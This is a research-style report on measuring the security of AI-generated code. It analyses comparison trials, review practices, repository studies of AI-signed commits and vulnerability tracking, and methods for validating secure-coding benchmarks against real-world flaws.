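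Egli and Balebako (2026) set out conditions for comparing the security of human-written and AI-generated code in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*. People and models should get identical instructions, and their code should run in the same environment with the same libraries. Researchers should match the participants' expertise to the model's ability and check that code works before judging its security. Earlier comparisons broke some of these conditions. In one, a single programmer wrote all the human answers to 72 tasks. Another gave models descriptions taken from finished human code, so people and models started from different tasks.

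Matching developers' expertise to a model's ability is the hardest condition to apply, because nobody knows which model corresponds to a developer with five years' experience. For a company deciding whether to use a model, the natural comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work, with their usual tools and time. As in comparisons between models, testers should judge security on the tasks that both the model and the developers completed, and report how many each completed.

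### Review when the volume of code grows

Everyone in these trials worked alone, so the trials didn't measure what a colleague would have caught. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the changes become part of the project, from January 2024 to April 2026.

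The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 pull requests before the growth and 3,100 after it, assuming the rates and the volume have the same starting point.

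| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | about 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | about 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | about 990 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. Reviewers didn't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Findings from public repositories are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a gap in review rates that disappears after weighting by contributor.

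At the company, the share of pull requests that developers merged into the project stayed flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable for faults that users or other developers quickly notice. The results are weak evidence about security, because a flaw like SQL injection doesn't show in ordinary use and so gives nobody a reason to undo the change. The merge rate is even less informative, because it can stay flat when reviewers become more lenient. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

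Whether this shift let more flaws through depends largely on how much the automated reviewers catch. Suppose a human review with comments catches half of the vulnerable changes, a silent approval catches 10%, and automated review catches nothing. The share of vulnerable changes that pass review then rises from about 76% to 85%. If automated review catches 30% of what people miss, the share falls from 71% to 63%. The share stays the same if automated review catches about 16%. Even at the 30% rate, the company would ship about 2.8 times as many vulnerable changes as before, because it makes 3.1 times as many changes. This assumes that the same proportion of changes start out vulnerable.

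### A trial that counts what survives review

Measuring the effect on shipped code requires a trial in which researchers attack the code after it has been through review. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides much of the guidance needed to design one. It covers whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether AI access caused the difference, how far the result generalises, whether the statistics are adequate, and whether others can check the work.

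The trial would randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues share code and review each other's work, so the effects of giving one member a coding agent would spread to the others. Each team would receive the same existing application and the same list of ordinary features to add, rather than tasks chosen to invite a known mistake. Half the teams would use a coding agent, with the model version fixed for the whole trial. The researchers would log tool use, since control teams might use AI anyway, but would analyse every team in its assigned group to avoid the problem that exclusions created in the Gemini study.

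Teams would review the changes as they normally do. Security testers who don't know which teams had the agent would then run each finished application in a realistic setup and try to exploit it. The main outcome would be the number of distinct exploitable flaws per application, alongside their severity and the number of features completed. If the testers also attacked the version saved before review, the researchers could see how many flaws review removed. The researchers could also plant known flaws in spare copies of the applications to estimate how many the testers miss.

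The obstacle is size. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. Suppose that control teams leave an average of four exploitable flaws and the agent reduces this to three. If the counts vary only as much as independent chance events would, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

teams per group = (2.81 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (4 + 3) / (4 − 3)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 93

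where 2.81 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80%. With three developers per team, that is nearly 560 people, several times as many as in any of the trials above. Real teams differ in skill, so the true requirement would be higher. Having each team build two applications, one with the agent and one without, would remove much of that variation. The order would have to be random, because a team may learn something from the agent that it then uses when working alone.

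## Comparing scores with vulnerabilities found in deployed software

Most evidence about AI-written code in real use comes from public repositories. These rarely show whether a person or an AI tool wrote a given line, a problem that benchmark testers don't have. Researchers have looked for AI-written code by checking developers' comments, signatures left by AI tools and coding style. They have also traced known vulnerabilities back to the changes that caused them. Much public code never runs anywhere an attacker could reach, so these studies are only partly about deployed software.

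### Files that developers labelled as AI-written

Some developers label AI-generated code with a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT". Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases that name ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer or Tabnine. They got 82,413 results, many of them duplicates or documents. They kept only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which left 7,703 files. In 586 of those, the phrase was outside a comment, often in an import statement, so the final set had 7,117 files. More than nine tenths of them named ChatGPT.

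CodeQL raised at least one alert with a CWE number in 861 files (12.1%). The rates for the two main tools were 16.2% and 18.5% in Python, 8.7% and 9.0% in JavaScript, and 2.5% and 7.1% in TypeScript. The 7.1% figure comes from two of 28 Copilot files. The language rates are based on a slightly larger total of 7,580 files, which would make the overall rate 11.4%.

MITRE's CWE list includes code-quality problems such as unused variables (CWE-563) and dead code (CWE-561), so an alert with a CWE number may have nothing to do with security. Schreiber and Tippe ran CodeQL with rules for both code quality and security, and 136 of the 238 findings in Copilot's Python code were unused variables. The 12.1% therefore includes files with no security flaw. It also leaves out files whose flaws CodeQL missed.

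The totals in Schreiber and Tippe's paper don't support their suggestion to use Copilot for Python and TypeScript and ChatGPT for JavaScript, which they base on lines of code per finding. For Python, Copilot's 38,697 lines and 238 findings work out to one finding per 163 lines, not the one per 1,739 that the paper reports. ChatGPT's totals work out to one per 229 lines, which is better than Copilot's rate. The totals also reverse the paper's order for TypeScript and JavaScript.

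The labels are uncertain because Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written. The first finding typically came 43 lines later, where a person may have written the code. They also acknowledge that students and less experienced developers may be more likely to leave such comments. About 61% of the repositories had no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so many were probably exercises or personal projects.

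Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, improved on this method. They searched for mentions of 11 tools up to the end of 2025 and found 44,616 files using the earlier study's filters. They then kept only the 19,816 files whose comments attributed the code to AI, excluding comments that mentioned a tool for another reason, such as to explain that the program sends requests to ChatGPT. The earlier study may therefore include many files without AI-written code, although some of the names added to the newer search, such as Gemini and Llama, may have produced more false matches.

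They also identified the function or file each comment described and compared that code with human code of similar length from the same repository, written before the first sign of AI use. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Unused variables and dead code account for about 70% of that gap. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.520 for human code.

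This comparison with human code is fairer than most, and it gives little reason to think the AI code in these projects is more dangerous than the human code beside it. It doesn't show that models write code as safely as people do, because developers chose which AI code to keep and may have corrected it first. The results also varied by language, with AI code having more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. Log injection, which models almost always get wrong in CWEval, was among the most common types of alert in the AI code.

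### Changes signed by AI tools

Coding agents often leave their names in a project's *commits*, which are recorded sets of changes. A commit may list Claude as co-author, for example, or come from a Copilot account. This is better evidence that an agent wrote the code than the presence of an AI tool's settings in the project. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI tools in commits that repair published vulnerabilities, warns that an instruction file for agents doesn't prove that an agent wrote the relevant lines.

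In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 signed commits by five AI assistants from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars each. They ran Semgrep on the code before and after each commit, and counted a security finding only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. By this measure, 5,142 commits (1.7%) added a security finding.

One of these commits contains the same mistake as the unsubscribe page. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, Copilot wrote code that inserts a user-supplied table name into an SQL query. The flaw remained for several weeks until a maintainer rewrote the code. Many of the other findings are less clear. One rule that warns about file paths built from variables produced 38% of them, and such a path is dangerous only if an attacker can influence it. Liu and colleagues judged 86% of a sample of findings to be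 real, but about 95% of all their findings concern code quality or ordinary bugs, so the sample is weak evidence about the security alerts.

The AI commits added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Of all the issues they added, security-related or not, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Developers may have fixed the rest, or removed them by deleting or rewriting the code for other reasons. Liu and colleagues did not analyse human commits in the same way, so we cannot tell from these figures whether people would have done better.

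Rates are low partly because most changes are unrelated to security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the AI ag pull requests it studied, all of which drew no comments, left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers only pull requests that deal with security. Semgrep flagged 24 of the 102 that were still open, or about 24%, which is 14 times the rate it found in Liu and colleagues' commits. The choice of security-related work probably explains much of the difference, though it may also contribute that pull requests can contain several commits and that these had not yet passed review.

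### Guessing authorship from style

AI-written code without a comment or signature is much harder to find. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined five existing detectors of AI-written text to try to recognise it. They tested the combination on human code from 2008 to 2010 and an equal amount of code from 11 language models. It classified 71.8% of the files correctly, with 71.6% precision and 72.2% recall. These figures imply that it mistakes about 29% of human files for AI-written code.

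The team then applied the detector to changes in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025. It labelled as AI-written 38.6% of documentation files, 34.5% of files containing core program logic, 22.3% of tests and 9.7% of configuration files. The paper's abstract says that AI code is concentrated in documentation, tests and other routine code, but the labelled share was much higher for core logic than for tests.

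If the detector's false-alarm rate were 29% for every type of file, the true AI share of core logic would be about 13%, and the shares for tests and configuration would be negative. Negative shares are impossible, so the error rate must vary with the type of file, and the detector's results may partly reflect which files resemble AI-written text. The detector also attributes 60% to 68% of contributions in 2022 to AI, although ChatGPT came out only late that year. If the 13% for core logic were right, only about 28% of the core files labelled as AI-written would be AI-written, so a comparison between "AI" and "human" files would mostly compare human code with human code.

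This weakens the findings about vulnerabilities, which come from more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. The detector attributed less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI overall, but 50.7% of those classed as CWE-1236 (spreadsheet files that can carry malicious formulas) and 43.1% of those classed as CWE-916 (stored passwords that are too easy to crack). Vulnerabilities attributed to AI and to humans were almost equally severe, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1. Attackers could reach 86.8% of those attributed to AI over a network, compared with 80.8% of those attributed to humans. Programming language might explain that gap, because the detector labels far more C# and TypeScript than C as AI-written, and developers use C# and TypeScript heavily for web software.

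Wang, Yu and colleagues also report in their abstract that when review is shallow, flaws introduced by AI last longer, stay exposed to the network and spread to more files and projects. This is plausible, and it would matter a great deal at companies where review has not kept up with the volume of code. But their results include no figures for how thorough the reviews were or how long flaws lasted after each kind of review, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis.

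### Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts with known vulnerabilities and looks for signs that AI tools introduced them. It collects public security advisories and finds the commit that repaired each flaw. It then traces the faulty code to its source with `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line. If that commit carries the signature of one of 40 AI tools, the project uses a language model to analyze the repair and assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

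Suppose the unsubscribe page belonged to a public project, and a developer fixed it by separating the address from the query. `git blame` would show which commit added the old line that joined them. If that commit listed Claude as co-author, the Radar would probably count the case. If a colleague had reformatted the line before the fix, `git blame` might show the colleague's commit instead, and the Radar could miss the case.

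The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the Radar had 74 confirmed cases among 43,849 advisories by 20 March 2026. The latest count, which runs to 24 March, is 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, and 43 of the 78 cases are of high or critical severity. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article from the second half of 2026, gives the same figures, so the public count seems not to have been updated since.

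Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. AI-generated code may have become less secure, but the increase could also come from more AI code of the same quality, or from more people searching for flaws in certain projects. Five of the ten most recent cases listed on the Radar's site come from one project, the AI assistant OpenClaw.

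Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told The Register that the count is a lower bound, because the Radar can't distinguish human-written code from code written by an AI tool that left no signature. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but only about 20 of its cases carry clear signs of AI. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. This estimate is rough because few projects resemble OpenClaw. The Radar also found a fix for only 24% of the advisories and can't trace the others. A few confirmed cases may be wrong too, since the project acknowledges that its language model can misclassify borderline ones.

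### Signatures and denominators

Relying on signatures makes tools that sign more of their commits look worse. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Claude Code always leaves a signature, while the suggestions Copilot makes as a developer types leave none. If two tools each caused 100 published vulnerabilities, but the first signed all its commits and the second signed one in ten, the Radar would find 100 cases for the first and about 10 for the second.

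Even with perfect attribution, a count of cases would not show how often a tool's code is flawed. A tool with 50 cases in a million commits has a better record than one with 10 cases in 50,000. Researchers therefore need the number of commits too, and they should count only signed commits and the cases found in them. If the second tool signed a tenth of its commits, and those were flawed as often as the rest, it would have a tenth of the cases and a tenth of the commits, so its rate would stay the same. That rate would describe only signed work, which for Copilot means its agent's commits and not its suggestions.

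Liu and colleagues' data allow such a comparison for scanner findings. Claude's commits added an average of 0.103 security issues each, and Copilot's added 0.045. But Claude's commits may be larger or involve riskier work, and Liu and colleagues note that differences in use could explain the gap. Comparing issues per changed line for similar work would be more informative. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, could help supply the totals.

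Dividing the Radar's 78 cases by its 46,831 advisories gives 0.17%, which is neither the flaw rate of AI code nor its share of all vulnerabilities. Counting only the advisories with a known repair raises the figure to about 0.7%. Infosecurity Magazine puts Claude Code's share of public commits at more than 4%. These figures don't show that AI code is unusually safe, because many recent advisories concern code older than these tools. A fair comparison would follow AI and human commits from the same month and count the vulnerabilities later found in each.

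### How a 40% benchmark rate and a low file rate can both be right

Some papers present benchmark and repository rates as if they measured the same thing. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a 45% failure rate in security tests and the 12.1% file rate in the same paragraph without explaining the difference. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) claims that a study of Copilot code on GitHub "confirms that benchmark-measured vulnerability rates materialize in production artifacts." That study, by Fu and colleagues, found weaknesses in nearly 30% of Python snippets and 25% of JavaScript ones, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026). These rates are fairly close to the 40% in *Asleep at the Keyboard*, but results depend heavily on what researchers count,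 as the table shows.

| What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Copilot programs for tasks that invite a known mistake | 40% insecure |
| Copilot snippets in GitHub projects (Python, JavaScript) | nearly 30%, 25% with a weakness |
| Open AI pull requests that deal with security | 24% flagged |
| Files with a comment naming an AI tool | 12.1% flagged |
| C, C++ and C# snippets from developers' ChatGPT conversations | at most 2.4% vulnerable |
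| Signed AI commits | 1.7% added a security finding |

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 snippets after scanning and manual inspection, a rate of 2.4%. Fu and colleagues also counted snippets, so the unit of counting alone can't explain why their rates are more than ten times as high.

The next table follows 1,000 AI-written files through the steps between a benchmark rate and a repository rate. The numbers are invented.

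| | Files |
|---|---|
| AI-written files | 1,000 |
| Contain a place where the benchmark's mistakes are possible (25%) | 250 |
| The model makes the mistake (40%) | 100 |
| The flaw survives review and later edits (60%) | 60 |
| The scanner detects it (50%) | 30 |
| Other files that the scanner flags, mostly for unused variables | 90 |
| All flagged files | 120 |

The benchmark rate is 40%, the published file rate is 12%, and the share of files with a real security flaw is 6%. All three figures correctly describe the same model. Many other combinations would also give 12%. For example, if the model failed 80% of the benchmark but half as many files contained a risky place, every later row would be the same. A file rate therefore can't confirm or refute a benchmark score unless someone also measures the steps between them.

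The largest reduction in the example occurs because three quarters of the files contain no security-relevant code, so the mistakes the benchmark tests for can't occur in them. Measuring per file can raise the rate, because a longer file has more places for a mistake. Rates per commit are so low partly because a commit may change only a few lines.

Mislabelling who wrote the code usually pulls the measured flaw rate for AI code towards the rate for human code. If 6% of AI-written files and 3% of human-written files are flawed, and a third of the files labelled as AI-written are really human-written, the measured rate for AI code will be 5%. Voluntary labels add a different error, because developers who label AI code may use it for different work from those who don't label it.

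Repositories also contain only the code that developers kept, while a benchmark counts every answer. The scan date also matters because most of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked had disappeared from the latest version of the project.

The delay before publication lowers counts of published vulnerabilities further. If people find 20% of the remaining flaws each year, they will have found about 11% of the flaws in a piece of code after six months and 89% after ten years. In the example, 60 files still contain a flaw. Suppose people report three of those flaws in the first year, the Radar finds a repair for 24% of the reported flaws, and half of the faulty commits carry a signature. The Radar would then confirm about one case for every 2,800 AI-written files.

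### What the repository studies leave out

None of these studies reports which flaws attackers used. Zhao said in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that "the vulnerabilities we found lead to breaches," but the Radar's public list gives only the severity, tool, programming language and description of each case. Researchers could check its 78 cases against lists of exploited vulnerabilities. If attackers exploited these cases as often as catalogued vulnerabilities in general, about 6%, researchers would find around five matches, and probably fewer because the flaws are so recent. With so few matches, they could detect only a very large difference in exploitation between AI and human code.

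Many flaws in deployed software would never enter these counts. A flaw in a single company's website rarely gets a CVE, since the catalogue covers products that others use. TechRadar's *Nearly all firms admit they have shipped code they know is vulnerable* describes research that found more than 5,000 live applications, built by chatting with an AI, that exposed company or personal data. Many had weak logins or none. This is more direct evidence of risk than a scan of source code, because the applications were online and the data was open to anyone. But the article doesn't say how many applications the researchers examined, or whether anyone stole the data. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) begins to cover such flaws by auditing whole applications and recording whether they are deployed.

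Public records also leave out private code, although companies probably write much of the software that attackers most want to reach. The records rarely show which model wrote the code, either. The Radar lists tools such as Claude Code, and Liu and colleagues combine all versions of each assistant, while benchmarks score individual models. To test whether models with better scores cause fewer vulnerabilities, researchers would first have to find out which model wrote each commit.

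## Testing whether a benchmark predicts real security outcomes

Linking benchmark scores to flaws in deployed code takes a large and expensive study. Cheaper tests can identify a poor benchmark before anyone runs such a study. The table lists six tests, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | Data needed | Result that counts against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of coverage | A sample of real code changes and several reviewers | Common security decisions have no matching task |
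| Agreement with other secure-coding benchmarks | Scores for the same models on at least two benchmarks | The benchmarks rank the models differently |
| Separation from general coding ability | Scores for those models on ordinary coding benchmarks too | Coding ability explains all of the agreement |
| Known groups | Programs or programmers whose relative security is already known | The score doesn't separate the groups |
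| Change after an intervention | Scores before and after the intervention, plus an independent check of security | The score changes and security doesn't, or the reverse |
| Prediction of later vulnerabilities | Flaws found in merged code from many models | Models with better scores leave just as many flaws |

### Coverage

Testers can check a benchmark's coverage by comparing it with real code changes. They could draw 200 recent changes at random from the kind of projects they care about and have several security engineers mark every decision that could have introduced a flaw. For each one, the engineers would then look for a benchmark task that requires the same decision. If a quarter of the marked decisions concern who may see which record, and no task does, the benchmark misses that quarter.

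The engineers should work independently, because experts may disagree about coverage. Caban suggests a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.70 for scoring safety and at least 0.80 when the result is used to decide whether to deploy a system. Alpha measures agreement between raters and is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, describe a pipeline in which language models write new tasks in the style of BaxBench, complete with functional tests and attacks. When people reviewed a sample of the tasks, they agreed poorly on whether the attacks were thorough enough.

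That judgement has a large effect on scores. The team also generated new attacks for BaxBench's own 28 scenarios and ran them on the same programs as the originals. More than twice as many working programs counted as insecure under the new attacks. A manual check of all 71 generated attacks found only one plainly unsound. However, attacks that exhaust a server's resources were often spurious in both sets, and the team left those out of its main results. Most of the extra findings are therefore probably real flaws that BaxBench's experts had not tested for.

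### Agreement and separation across 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested agreement and separation by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks measure capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 measure safety properties such as refusing harmful requests. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure.

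For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Benchmarks that share a label should correlate strongly, and more so than benchmarks with different labels.

The main analysis covers 48 benchmarks, after excluding eight that gave unreliable rankings. Many safety benchmarks disagreed with others that had the same label. Correlations were often close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. By contrast, capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" correlated with those labelled "knowledge" about as strongly as with one another, so the labels don't seem to mark separate abilities. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is badly made, since a concept like bias may have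 several parts that vary independently.

When the researchers sorted benchmarks by scoring method (multiple choice, exact matching or scoring by a language model), a shared method had about twice as much influence on the correlation between benchmarks as a shared concept label. Similarly, two secure-coding benchmarks that both use CodeQL might agree because CodeQL misses the same kinds of vulnerabilities in both.

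Desai and colleagues also checked whether individual benchmarks were labeled correctly. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is supposed to measure bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A similar check could show whether a secure-coding benchmark mostly measures programming skill.

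None of the 56 benchmarks is meant to measure secure coding or programming skill, so the weak agreement among safety benchmarks is a reason to check secure-coding benchmarks but isn't evidence about them. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers run a new benchmark on some of the same 53 models and compare the results with the published data. This method also applies to secure-coding benchmarks, but it would require the models' scores on ordinary coding tests as well.

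### What secure-coding benchmarks agree on

*SoK* reports how often ten models produce code that is both secure and working on CWEval and on BaxBench. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks, calculated from those rates, is 0.91, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98. This is strong agreement given how much the tasks differ, since CWEval tests single functions and BaxBench tests whole server applications.

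However, agreement between CWEval and BaxBench is fairly easy to get with these ten models because their abilities differ so much. They range from CodeLlama-13B, which scored 21.8% on CWEval and 0.5% on BaxBench, to GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which scored 60.5% and 34.2%. Almost any coding test would rank these two models in the same order. Three of the ten are also closely related, because SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are security-trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B. The original Qwen2.5-14B came fifth on CWEval and eighth on BaxBench.

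*DualGauge* (2025) introduces a third benchmark and compares it with these two on three models. All three benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but two random rankings of three models would match one time in six. The CWEval scores in *DualGauge* match those in *SoK* to the decimal, so the two comparisons probably share data.

Von Arx and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between two sets of 40 tasks that their pipeline generated with different language models. Because one pipeline made both sets, they resemble two versions of the same exam. The correlation is good evidence that the ranking is repeatable, but the percentages are less consistent across benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote secure, working code for 60% of BaxBench's tasks but only 36% of those in the pipeline's main set, although it wrote working code about equally often in both (81% and 83%).

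Rankings may also depend on task size. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* has single-function and whole-repository versions of the same scenarios. On the 52 scenarios used for every model, GPT-5.6 Sol's secure-and-working rate rose from 23.1% for functions to 42.3% for repositories, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's stayed near 25%. Because the two models differ widely only on repositories, CWEval and BaxBench might agree less about the newest models than about the ten in *SoK*.

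Part of the 0.91 must come from general coding ability, because a program has to work before it can succeed on either benchmark. A *partial correlation* estimates how much agreement would remain among models of equal ability:

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>AB</sub> − *r*<sub>AG</sub> × *r*<sub>BG</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>AG</sub><sup>2</sup>) × (1 − *r*<sub>BG</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Here *r*<sub>AB</sub> is the correlation between the two secure-coding benchmarks, and *r*<sub>AG</sub> and *r*<sub>BG</sub> are their correlations with general coding ability. If *r*<sub>AG</sub> and *r*<sub>BG</sub> are both 0.90, adjusting for coding ability reduces the correlation between the benchmarks from 0.91 to 0.53. If both are 0.95, it falls to 0.08, leaving almost nothing specific to security. The adjustment therefore requires a good measure of coding ability, since a noisy one would remove too little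 of its effect.

Kearns's analysis of leaderboard results gives some reason to think the effort is worthwhile. Separating a model's size from its abilities improved predictions of its performance on benchmarks left out of the analysis.

Comparing only working programs is another way to reduce the influence of coding ability. *SoK* reports the share of working programs that were secure for Qwen2.5-14B and its two security-trained versions. On CWEval, the shares were nearly identical, at 59% to 61.5%. On BaxBench, they ranged from 30% for the original model to 49% for SafeCoder. The BaxBench difference may be partly chance, because each figure comes from only about 40 to 70 working applications. Still, these figures do not show that the two benchmarks give consistent security results for working code.

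### Known groups

Researchers can check a benchmark by running it on programs whose correct ranking they already know. For example, a program that does nothing should score zero. Caban cites an evaluation of AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. A secure-coding benchmark without functional tests fails the same check.

Known groups can also consist of people, such as security engineers and first-year students. If both groups attempt the same tasks and score about the same, either the tasks don't require security knowledge or the oracle misses what the engineers do better. Only 32.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people.

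To check whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, researchers could train copies of one model on code with different shares of planted flaws, say none, 10% and 50%. A sound benchmark should rank the copies in that order, provided the training changed how they write code. Researchers would have to confirm that change separately, for example by having experts review a sample of the code. SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL both had security training and still scored slightly or clearly below Qwen2.5-14B, which had none, on CWEval. That doesn't count against CWEval, because the training may not have worked.

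### Scores before and after an intervention

An intervention is a stronger test because researchers change only one thing about the model. They also need to judge security independently of the intervention, so they can't fairly use an analyser that guided the changes. Tessa and colleagues found that even an independent analyser can pass code that doesn't work.

Attack tests can also mislead. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that respond to an analyser's alert by making a web server accept connections only from the machine it runs on. The rate of successful attacks then falls because the test attacks can't reach the application, but visitors can't reach it either, so it fails the functional tests.

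*SoK* tested seven interventions on both CWEval and BaxBench. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention changed the secure-and-working rate. In self-criticism, the model reviews and revises its own code.

| Intervention | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B: security reminder | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: self-criticism | −4.2 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: SafeCoder training | −0.9 | +4.6 |
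| Qwen2.5-14B: PurpCodeRL training | −10.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini: security reminder | +11.8 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini: self-criticism | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini: coding-agent tools | +31.1 | +7.6 |

Scores move in the same direction on both benchmarks in only four of the seven cases. Several changes are too small to mean much, since *SoK* sampled one answer per task and a change of 0.9 points on CWEval is a single task. SafeCoder's gain on BaxBench is also uncertain because *SoK* reports its score as both 8.4% and 4.8%. The table uses 8.4%, which fits the paper's other figures. Still, a method can appear to help on one benchmark but not on another that ranks models in nearly the same order.

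A change meant to improve security can lower a model's benchmark score. During self-criticism on one CWEval task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced an older encryption mode with a stronger one. The benchmark's decryption step relied on the older mode, so the program no longer did what the task required.

*SecPI* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a method that trains reasoning models to consider security without being reminded. On CWEval, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 22 to 30 points. On BaxBench, the differences in the share of programs that were both secure and working were small, and the paper advises caution in interpreting them. A company that builds whole applications should therefore not expect a gain on CWEval to carry over in full.

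### Designing a prediction study

The strongest test is whether models with better scores leave fewer flaws in software that people use. Researchers should define the outcome before collecting any data, for example as *confirmed exploitable flaws per 1,000 merged AI-written changes, found within six months*. "Confirmed" could mean that a tester carried out a working attack on a copy of the application. Researchers who leave the definition open could try scanner alerts, CVEs and severity-weighted counts, then report whichever happened to correlate with the benchmark.

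Researchers should also choose the benchmark measure in advance. The conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that fail the security tests, is a sensible choice because developers rarely merge code that doesn't work.

The data would have to come from companies or tool makers that record which model wrote each change, since public repositories rarely do. For each model, the researchers would draw a random sample of merged changes, including ones with no obvious connection to security. The testers who attack the code should not know which model wrote it.

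A regression can then compare models while allowing for differences in their work:

log(expected flaws) = log(number of changes) + *a* + *b* × benchmark score + language + project type + review policy

The coefficient *b* shows how the flaw rate changes with the score when the other factors are equal. If *b* is close to zero and its interval is narrow, the benchmark doesn't predict the outcome. If the interval is wide and includes zero, the study was too small to show whether it does.

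Developers who trust a high-scoring model may check its code less. Adjusting for the review each change received would then hide one way the model affects risk, so the regression should instead adjust for the review policy each company had before it adopted the model. Testers could also attack a sample of changes as they stood before review. The flaws they found would show whether the benchmark predicts flaws in the code the model writes, though the flaws left after review are closer to real risk.

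Model upgrades provide natural experiments, because when a company's coding tool switches to a new model on a particular day, the developers, projects and reviewers stay mostly the same. Suppose the new model's conditional vulnerability rate is 20%, compared with 30% for the old one, so the benchmark predicts a third fewer flaws. In the projects that switched, flaws fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 changes. In similar projects that kept the old model, they fall from 10 to 9, perhaps because of better scanning. If the projects that switched would otherwise have followed the same trend, they would have had 9 flaws per 1,000 changes instead of 6, so the upgrade cut flaws by a third, as the benchmark predicted.

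This comparison can still be misleading if developers give the new model harder work, or if the tool maker changes other features on the same day. Correct predictions about individual weaknesses are harder to attribute to other causes. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that some new models were safer overall but worse on particular weaknesses, and they urge vendors to compare each version with the last one weakness by weakness. If the benchmark correctly predicts which flaws become more common after an upgrade, a general improvement in models can't explain its success.

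### How many models the study needs

Noise in either measurement hides part of the relationship between them. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the true correlation between secure coding on the benchmark and secure coding at work is 0.7, the benchmark's reliability is 0.8, and the outcome's is 0.5. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

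0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7 × √0.4 ≈ 0.44

With ten models, even this fairly strong relationship would be hard to see. The standard method for calculating an interval converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

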